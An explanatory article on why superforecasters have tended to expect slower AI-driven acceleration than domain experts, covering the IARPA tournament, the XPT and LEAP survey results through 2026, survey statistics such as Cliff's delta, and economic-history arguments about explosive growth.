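# Why superforecasters have expected slower AI-driven acceleration than domain experts

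## Superforecasters, domain experts and the meaning of acceleration

Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Since 2022, superforecasters and domain experts (people who work on AI or study its effects) have answered the same questions about artificial intelligence in several surveys. Where the two groups differ, the superforecasters have usually expected slower change, although by spring 2026 the gap had narrowed and on some questions had reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) conducted the main surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members have answered questions roughly every month since June 2025. How to interpret the gap depends on who is in each group and what they do or do not expect to speed up.

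### The tournament and the top 2%

The word "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting competition that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA funded five university teams to predict the kinds of events that intelligence analysts have to judge. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Every question had a deadline and a checkable answer, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011.

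The team graded its forecasters by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between forecast and outcome for "yes" plus the same for "no". Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe.

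After the tournament's first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reasoned that if those people had merely been lucky, their scores would move back towards the average in the second year, but this did not happen. The elite teams' Brier scores (lower is better) averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with about 0.4 and 0.16 for ordinary teams.

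That result doesn't separate individual skill from the benefit of good colleagues, since the best forecasters were now working with each other. The researchers saw the same persistence two years in a row, and in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* they called superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". Cleaner evidence of individual skill comes from forecasters outside the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of them through 199 questions over two years. After the first 25 questions closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions.

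AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports, using figures from Tetlock's book, that only about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters was 0.65. The 2% cutoff also doesn't mark a natural boundary. As the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out, two percent of any group are in its top two percent, and nobody has shown a break in ability at that point.

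Today's AI surveys define superforecasters slightly more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts anyone who reached the top 2% in any single year of the IARPA tournament, as well as people Good Judgment Inc. later added to its pool for high accuracy on its public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament, and some earned the title more than a decade before the 2025 survey.

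### What the record covers

Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and concerned elections, wars, treaties, debt ratings and commodity prices. The AI survey questions are about 2030, 2040 and 2050, and often concern technical matters such as how well a model will do on a mathematics test. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance at about five years. He wrote that he knew of no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious.

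There is some reason to think forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that people who did well on one region, type or length of question tended to do well on the others. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, describe superforecasters as "super-generalists", because the tournament covered too many topics for anyone to master them all. They also cite a comparison in which superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. But the analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may well have been guessing outside their field, such as a specialist on East Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how generalists perform against specialists within the specialists' own fields.

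The same research also suggests that subject knowledge matters. In the two-year sample, scores on a test of current affairs predicted accuracy about as well as scores on intelligence tests did (a correlation of 0.22 in each case). Superforecasters won at geopolitical forecasting partly because they knew a lot about geopolitics. Their tournament scores cannot establish whether they know enough about AI.

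In a session of about 45 minutes, the project taught the tournament's volunteers to start with the *outside view*, which means forecasting from a base rate, or how often or how fast something happened in a reference class of comparable past cases. Tetlock recommends then adjusting the base rate cautiously using the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. For example, a question from November 2011 asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. A forecaster would first consider how often rulers who face an uprising fall within twelve weeks, and then how loyal the army was and who was arming the rebels. AI Impacts reports that forecasts whose writers said they had used comparison classes averaged a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best technique (lower is better), though questions with obvious precedents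 may have been easier. With AI, a forecaster might base the outside view on what earlier technologies did to economic growth and the inside view on how current systems are improving, but people disagree about which past cases belong in the reference class.

### Who counts as a domain expert

Superforecasters are identified by a rule, but "domain expert" has no fixed definition, and its meaning varies between surveys. LEAP's first paper drew on 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most earlier surveys of AI experts had gone to authors at machine-learning conferences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report results for 69 economists separately and use "AI experts" for a combined group of 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals. An economist who studies automation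 therefore counts towards the expert median in LEAP but is not one of the "AI experts" in the economic survey.

A statement such as "experts expect faster growth than superforecasters" can therefore be true of one survey's experts and false of another's, even if nobody has changed their mind. The two labels can also overlap, since a superforecaster can know machine learning and some experts may be excellent forecasters. Unlike superforecasters, though, most experts have no scored forecasting record. LEAP rewards accuracy as its questions resolve, so its experts will eventually have one.

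### Three kinds of speed

"AI will speed things up" can refer to research, work or the economy, and a forecaster can believe it about one but not the others.

The narrowest claim concerns AI research. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If they speed up that work, the next systems will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) devoted a round of LEAP to this mechanism because some experts believe it will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

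A second claim is about how much of the work people are now paid to do will be taken over by AI. It matters whether the question is about what AI systems can do or what employers use them for. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters that the survey's scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use. LEAP's measure, the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, is milder because people still work those hours.

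Economic growth is the broadest of the three, and the surveys usually measure it as the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Faster research might barely affect growth if the new systems spread slowly or automate tasks that make up a small part of the economy. Growth could also rise without faster research if firms made better use of existing systems.

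In each case, acceleration means a rise in the *rate* of change, which is easy to confuse with fast progress. For example, an AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. Starting from one hour, the time horizon doubles every year in the middle column below, while in the right-hand column it doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and quintuples in the fourth.

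| Year | Steady exponential progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 120 hours |

The steady column also shows large gains, from one hour in the first year to eight in the fourth. But the system's rate of improvement stays at one doubling a year, so a forecaster who expects 16 hours is predicting a sixteenfold improvement and no acceleration. The columns are identical after one year, and after two they differ by an amount that a noisy measurement could hide. This is one reason people looking at the same data can disagree about whether a speed-up has begun. Similarly, an economy that grows by 2.5% every year gets steadily richer without accelerating. It accelerates if its growth rises to 4%, even though that is still much slower than doubling every year.

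### How surveys compare two groups

Most comparisons start with the median, which is the middle value when a group's best guesses are put in order. A median doesn't show how much people disagree, so surveys add a range. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 18% for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. A quarter of them answered 9% or less and a quarter answered 30% or more, which shows how much they disagreed with each other. LEAP also asks each person for a low figure that the true value has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The typical expert put these at 9% and 28%, which shows how unsure individuals are of their own answers. The two ranges are close here, but they can differ, because people can give similar best guesses even when each of them is very uncertain.

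Karger and colleagues asked for both unconditional forecasts, which give what a person expects, all things considered, and conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event has happened. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year over 2025–2029, but 3.3% assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

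Conditional forecasts help locate a disagreement that unconditional forecasts can hide entirely. Suppose Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% economic growth if it happens, while Ben gives it a 40% chance and expects only 3%. Both expect 2% otherwise. Ann's average forecast is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4%, and Ben's is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4%. Their averages match even though Ann thinks rapid progress is much less likely than Ben does and expects it to raise growth much more.

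To express how far two whole groups differ, LEAP uses a statistic called Cliff's delta (δ). It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts who gave the higher figure:

δ = (pairs in which the expert is higher − pairs in which the superforecaster is higher) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three experts forecast 10%, 20% and 40%, and two superforecasters forecast 8% and 25%. Matching each expert with each superforecaster gives six pairs. The experts who forecast 10% and 20% are each above one superforecaster and below the other, and the expert who forecast 40% is above both. The expert is higher in four pairs and lower in two, so δ = (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that every expert's forecast was higher than every superforecaster's, 0 would mean that neither group tends to be higher, and a negative value would mean that superforecasters tend to be higher.

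In LEAP, for example, experts gave a median of 18% on assisted work hours and members of the public gave 10%, with a δ of 0.29. This means that if we paired a random expert with a random member of the public, the expert would give the higher figure about 65 times out of 100, leaving ties aside. The two groups overlap heavily even though one median is nearly twice the other.

Neither the median nor δ reflects how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the expert at 40% in the five-person example had answered 95%, the experts' median would still be 20% and δ would still be 0.33. This is useful for most questions, since one wild guess cannot distort the result, but it is a limitation for acceleration, because a few people who expect explosive growth may not change either figure.

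## How large the gap is and how it has changed since 2022

In 2022 the median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than the median expert did. By spring 2026 the two groups gave almost the same forecasts of AI's long-run impact, and superforecasters expected some capabilities to arrive sooner than experts did. FRI changed its questions and its panel between those dates, so the two comparisons do not measure exactly the same thing.

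### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran for four months in 2022 and collected forecasts about existential and catastrophic risks from 169 people. Over four stages, participants revised their own forecasts and wrote rationales with teammates. FRI gave prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, FRI scored them with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will answer. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

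*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while later FRI publications count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The discrepancy matters little for the AI forecasts because only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists answered the main question about timing.

For that question, participants forecast when a single AI system would first meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI specialists' was 2046. Participants also gave a range they thought 90% likely to contain the true date. This range typically ran from 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters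 and from 2029 to 2100 for AI specialists, so each group's median fell well inside the other's range.

The median of nine answers is the fifth-highest answer, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved it by years. A broader group of 23 or 24 experts, which included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, also gave 2046. This makes the figure slightly more credible, although most of that group did not work on AI.

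Forecasters also estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written widely about machine intelligence, was to affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Most superforecasters evidently thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed with the specialists mainly about whether it would arrive by 2050.

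As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of AI specialists' dates grew by 35%. The specialists' spread tripled on the Bostrom question, but in a group of five, one person changing their mind could cause that increase.

Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI asked most of the participants further questions, this time without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. The 23 AI specialists who replied gave a median 20% chance of AGI by 2070, and superforecasters gave 13%. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully or to transform the world as much as that would. The larger sample also shows that the tournament's specialist figures were unreliable. In the tournament, five specialists had given a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than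 15% in some year before 2100, but the 23 specialists gave 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

The size of the gap also depended on how FRI asked the question. About 26% of superforecasters and 36% of all experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, a gap of 10 percentage points. When the survey instead asked whether they agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, which is nearly the same event, 38% of superforecasters and 61% of experts agreed, a gap of 23 points.

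Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's own inputs gave a 46% chance of this by 2050. Replacing some of those inputs with superforecasters' medians, while keeping Cotra's estimate of the necessary computing power, lowered the chance to about 20%. The 20% figure is not a superforecaster's own forecast, but it suggests that superforecasters had slower timelines in 2022 partly because they expected slower progress in the resources behind AI, and not only because they believed general intelligence would be very hard to build.

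Other forecasters expected advanced AI much sooner than the XPT's superforecasters did. At the end of October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2028 for an easier version of the advanced AI question and 2040 for a harder one. Both are earlier than the XPT specialists' 2046. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, using its own definition. Forecasting regularly did not by itself lead people to expect slow progress. The XPT measured the gap between one pool of superforecasters and one small set of specialists.

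### A modest lean in the 2025 surveys

LEAP allows a firmer comparison because it has many more participants. In its first three waves, in 2025, 60 superforecasters answered the same questions as the experts. Murphy and colleagues selected 14 questions for which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant more AI progress. On many of these, participants gave low, middle and high estimates for several dates, so the 14 questions produced 68 forecasts. The researchers compared the two groups on each forecast with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group's answers rank higher than chance would explain.

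The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 47 of the 68 forecasts (69%). Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 18 (26%) and more on three (4%). The researchers counted a difference as real if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Two groups with identical views would therefore still differ on three or four of the 68, and superforecasters would be higher about as often as lower. The 18-to-three split points to a real tendency among superforecasters to expect slower progress.

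But the 68 forecasts are far from independent. Six of the 18 on which superforecasters were lower come from one question about self-driving taxis, and all three on which they were higher come from a question about AI-discovered drugs in 2040. Without the taxi question, superforecasters were lower on 12 of the remaining 62, or about one in five.

"Statistically indistinguishable" forecasts can still differ, because a test with a sample of only 60 people can miss a modest difference. By the same test, experts and the general public were indistinguishable on only 9% of forecasts, partly because 1,400 members of the public took part, which made even slight differences detectable.

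Cliff's delta is a better guide to the size of the gap. Across the 68 forecasts it was 0.098, or 9.8%, which means that, leaving ties aside, a random expert would predict faster progress than a random superforecaster in only about 55 pairs out of 100 and slower progress in the other 45. It does not mean that the forecasts themselves differed by 9.8%.

For experts and the public, the corresponding figure was 16%, or 58 pairs out of 100. By this measure, superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was, though the difference is smaller than the counts of significant results suggest. The overall figure for superforecasters and experts averages differences in opposite directions. Delta reached 0.45 for self-driving taxis in 2027 and −0.23 for AI-discovered drugs in 2040, where superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts.

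Superforecasters also expected AI to use less electricity and have less effect on society than experts did. The panel's four kinds of expert gave detectably different answers in only 7.8% of the comparisons between them, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Those subgroups are small, so the tests could have missed real differences, but the gap between experts and superforecasters was easier to detect than any gap between kinds of expert, such as economists and engineers.

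Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered AI research and the companies that do it. The Forecasting Research Institute again found that the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, and that experts usually expected more progress where they disagreed. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, up from 36 in 2024. The difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Asked when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, experts gave a median of 2032 and superforecasters 2033.

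Superforecasters also expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 10% of new hires at large technology companies in 2040, compared with the experts' 7.8%. This could mean they expected AI to replace less of the work that beginners do, but some participants explained their hiring forecasts by the state of the economy rather than by AI.

These differences between medians were much smaller than the disagreement within each group. On a hard programming test, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. Many superforecasters therefore expected much faster progress than the typical expert, even though superforecasters as a group tended to expect slower progress.

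### Convergence and partial reversal in 2026

The clearest evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from a question that FRI asked twice, in summer 2025 and in wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Participants divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

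The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the two groups' answers were nearly the same by 2026. Experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

Changes in who answers could shift the panel averages, so FRI also followed the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. This roughly halved the gap, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. The outcome these superforecasters most often considered the most likely changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

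About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The overall rise is the net result of many small revisions and some large ones that partly cancelled out. Superforecasters may have had more to correct. Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated progress over the preceding 18 months more than experts had.

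On AGI, the order reversed, with superforecasters giving the earlier median date. Wave 8 described AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

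Three years is a small difference, since the typical expert's middle 50% range ran from 2039 to 2065. The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it does not. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and puts half of that chance before 2050, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That happens around 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065.

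The reversal in the groups' order is better supported than any figure for how far either group moved. Compared directly with the XPT's dates, these dates suggest that superforecasters moved 13 years closer and experts moved four years further away, but the experts' apparent shift probably comes from the change in definition. A system could pass a Turing test, answer interview problems and learn an Atari game long before it outperformed strong professionals in every office occupation. The 2026 panel also included far more AI experts than the nine who answered in 2022.

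On software, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts by a wider margin. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming and related tasks that AI can complete, in terms of how long they take human experts. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

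These answers imply less acceleration than the early dates might suggest. When wave 8 opened, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and superforecasters 3.5, both about 2.3 times the starting figure in eight months. Getting from there to eight hours requires multiplying by about 2.3 again. Superforecasters' median date of 2028 allows one to two years for this, and experts' median date allows three to four. Both groups' medians therefore imply that progress would slow after 2026, more sharply in the experts' case, so even the superforecasters' 2028 is not a forecast of accelerating progress. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so possibly few participants held exactly this view.

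Two later surveys, in summer 2026, show no general return of the old gap. Wave 9, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a median chance of 70% and experts 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Both also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A high forecast of harm can reflect doubts about safety as much as confidence in fast progress, so the superforecasters' higher estimate of harm is weaker evidence about expected speed than the answers to the software question.

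In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated how much American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. Both groups' median answer was about $450 for 2026 and, if AI progressed rapidly, $1,500 for 2030. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that superforecasters still expected AI to have less effect on deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert forecast 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but their two forecasts differed by less.

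These accounts of the 2026 waves report selected comparisons, and their wording can matter. Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits superforecasters, objected to FRI's summary of wave 5. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would match them at forecasting, and that the full report gave a different impression.

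The table below groups the main forecasts by subject. Only the two rows on overall impact can show a trend, because the same people answered the same question twice. The questions in the other rows used different definitions and were put to different panels. The 2022 expert figures include only AI specialists.

| Subject | Question | When asked | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
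| Capabilities | Year that advanced AI arrives | 2022 | 2060 | 2046 |
| Capabilities | Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 2022 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Capabilities | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Nov 2022–Feb 2023 | 13% | 20% |
| Capabilities | Year that AGI arrives, if before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Capabilities | Year that AI completes eight-hour software tasks | Apr–May 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
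| Overall impact | Average level expected by 2040 | Summer 2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| Overall impact | Average level expected by 2040 | Apr–May 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| AI industry | Capacity of the largest data centres in 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| AI industry | Year of three $10 billion companies with at most five employees | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2033 | 2032 |
| Harm | Chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 70% | 62% |
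| Value to users | Monthly payment to give up AI in 2026 | June–July 2026 | $450 | $450 |

### Where a gap remains

The remaining differences are mostly about what happens after AI systems become capable. Everyone answering the wave 10 question on disease had to assume the same rapid progress, so superforecasters who expected fewer lives saved must have doubted how much the technology would change, not whether it would arrive. Their much lower forecasts for self-driving taxis in 2025 fit this pattern, since the taxis already carried passengers and the question was how widely they would spread. The forecast for AI-discovered drugs does not fit, and anyone who claims that superforecasters generally expect slow diffusion has to explain it.

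Superforecasters also still consider sudden change less likely than experts do. They gave lower odds in a small pilot study of whether AI progress would speed up threefold, and in wave 8 they gave slightly less probability to the highest level of impact. Both results are consistent with their expecting eight-hour software tasks sooner than experts do, because AI could reach that milestone at the existing rate of improvement. General doubt about AI's capabilities could explain much of the disagreement in 2022, but by 2026 superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, so such doubt is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

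## Base rates from economic history

Superforecasters learned in the IARPA tournament to start from the outside view, and economic history gives them a reason to doubt that AI will speed up growth. The leading economies have grown at close to the same average rate for about 150 years, through several inventions that transformed daily life. This can explain the gap between superforecasters and domain experts only if history supports a forecast of steady growth and superforecasters rely on it more than experts do, and there are reasons to question both conditions.

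### From reference class to forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained how he used a base rate to forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Their share at the end of 2024 was an estimated 0.27%.

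Mayland used the spread of earlier technologies as his reference class. They typically spread slowly at first, then fast, and finally levelled off, and he judged that self-driving taxis were near the start of the fast stretch. He took his growth rate from the recent trend, a doubling every year. He considered what could push the figure off that trend, such as a regulatory backlash after an accident or Tesla suddenly turning its existing cars into driverless taxis, but he stayed with the trend. Three doublings take 0.27% to about 2.2% in 2027, and three more take it to 17.3% in 2030.

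The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year (0.27 × 3³ ≈ 7.3). Mayland was therefore predicting very fast growth without acceleration, while the experts' median implied that growth would speed up. A base rate can imply enormous change if a growth rate is what has stayed constant, but people disagree about what has stayed constant in economic growth.

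### A century and a half at 2%

Charles Jones notes in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for nearly 150 years. At that rate it doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150. Output fell well below this path during the Great Depression but later returned to it. Over the same period Americans adopted electric power, the car, the computer and the internet. None of these started a period of permanently faster growth, though any of them might have seemed to at the time.

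Economists call these inventions general-purpose technologies because people use them in almost every industry. If AI is another, the outside view is that it will help keep growth near 2% and won't raise the rate for long. Karger and colleagues report that the economists they surveyed, who count as domain experts, also explained their near-trend forecasts partly by historical base rates and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies.

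The table shows why the choice of growth rate matters so much. The first rate, 2.5%, is the median forecast for US growth in each of the five groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed. Economists expected 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly, and 30% is a common threshold for "explosive" growth. The rates apply to the whole economy, so they include population growth, unlike Jones's 2%.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
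|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would make the economy about a quarter larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. That would be a big change for a government's budget, but the US grew about that fast in the decades after the Second World War. No large economy has ever sustained growth close to 30% a year.

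The 150-year record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because it contains few technologies comparable to AI. If there were five, and each had a 30% chance of permanently raising the growth rate, the chance that none would do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Five failures are therefore a reason to lower the odds for a sixth technology, but they don't show that those odds are close to zero.

Steady growth also took more and more research to maintain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that US research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without any rise in productivity growth. On one reading, AI will just keep growth from falling, as the increase in research effort did before it. But if growth depends on how quickly research effort expands, AI systems that could do research might expand it far faster than training and hiring people can.

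### The longer record

Economic growth has varied greatly over thousands of years. Angus Maddison, who reconstructed historical national accounts, estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. Growth reached almost 5% between 1950 and 1973, then fell to about 3%. Someone in 1800 who used the previous few centuries as a base rate would not have predicted the faster growth that came with the Industrial Revolution.

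Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes this history as a series of jumps between hunting, farming and industry. Hanson found that output grew at a roughly constant rate within each era, but about a hundred times faster than in the era before. If the pattern continued, another era might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. Hanson thought the evidence for this was weak, which is fair, since the pattern rests on two transitions.

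David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. In a *hyperbolic* model, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to output:

dY/dt = kY²

Here Y is output and k is a constant. Suppose an economy grows at 1% a year when its size is 1, 2% when its size is 2 and 4% when its size is 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. All the doublings together take 100 years, at which point output is infinite. Under steady exponential growth, output never becomes infinite, because each doubling takes as long as the last.

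Roodman's own model has a more flexible exponent and adds random shocks. When fitted to estimates of world output going back 12,000 years, it gave 2047 as the median date for output to become infinite. Roodman did not expect that to happen, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent history suggests. Growth since the 1970s has also been slower than the model would predict.

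In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could cause explosive growth by 2100. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. He accepted that output per person in the leading economies had grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but argued that the acceleration of growth over a longer period of history made explosive growth plausible.

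### Which history applies

Knowing why growth sped up for so long and then stopped accelerating would help decide between these records. A common explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population.

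Extending a hyperbola into the future assumes that the mechanism behind it will keep working, and a famous forecast failed because of this assumption. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which the title of their paper in *Science* called "Doomsday". The fit was good at the time, but population growth peaked within about a decade, and the date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

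Davidson replies that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, an economy can turn extra output into more computers, and so into more workers and ideas, without needing population growth. On this view, the last 150 years are the exception, a period when the number of minds could not grow as fast as wealth, and it would end once machines could replace people.

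Sceptics doubt that there was ever a smooth acceleration for AI to restore. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel pointed out that figures for premodern output are largely guesswork. They may fit equally well with thousands of years of slow growth followed by one exceptional event, the Industrial Revolution. If so, the long record contains a single large acceleration with its own causes, and cannot provide a reliable base rate for such events.

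This objection weakens the historical argument for explosive growth, but not the argument from how AI would work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu focus on the second argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and give three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster. AI workers could be added as output grows, so the old feedback would return; their number could increase very quickly; and automating many tasks in a short period would itself cause a large jump in output. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. They conclude that most of the objections are unlikely to be decisive by themselves, but nobody should be highly confident in explosive growth.

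According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Someone who accepts that figure and gives such AI a 60% chance of arriving in time should give explosive growth at least a 30% chance. The XPT's participants gave much lower probabilities. In the follow-up survey, even the AI specialists, who were more confident than superforecasters that AGI was coming, gave only a 5% chance to growth at half of Davidson's threshold.

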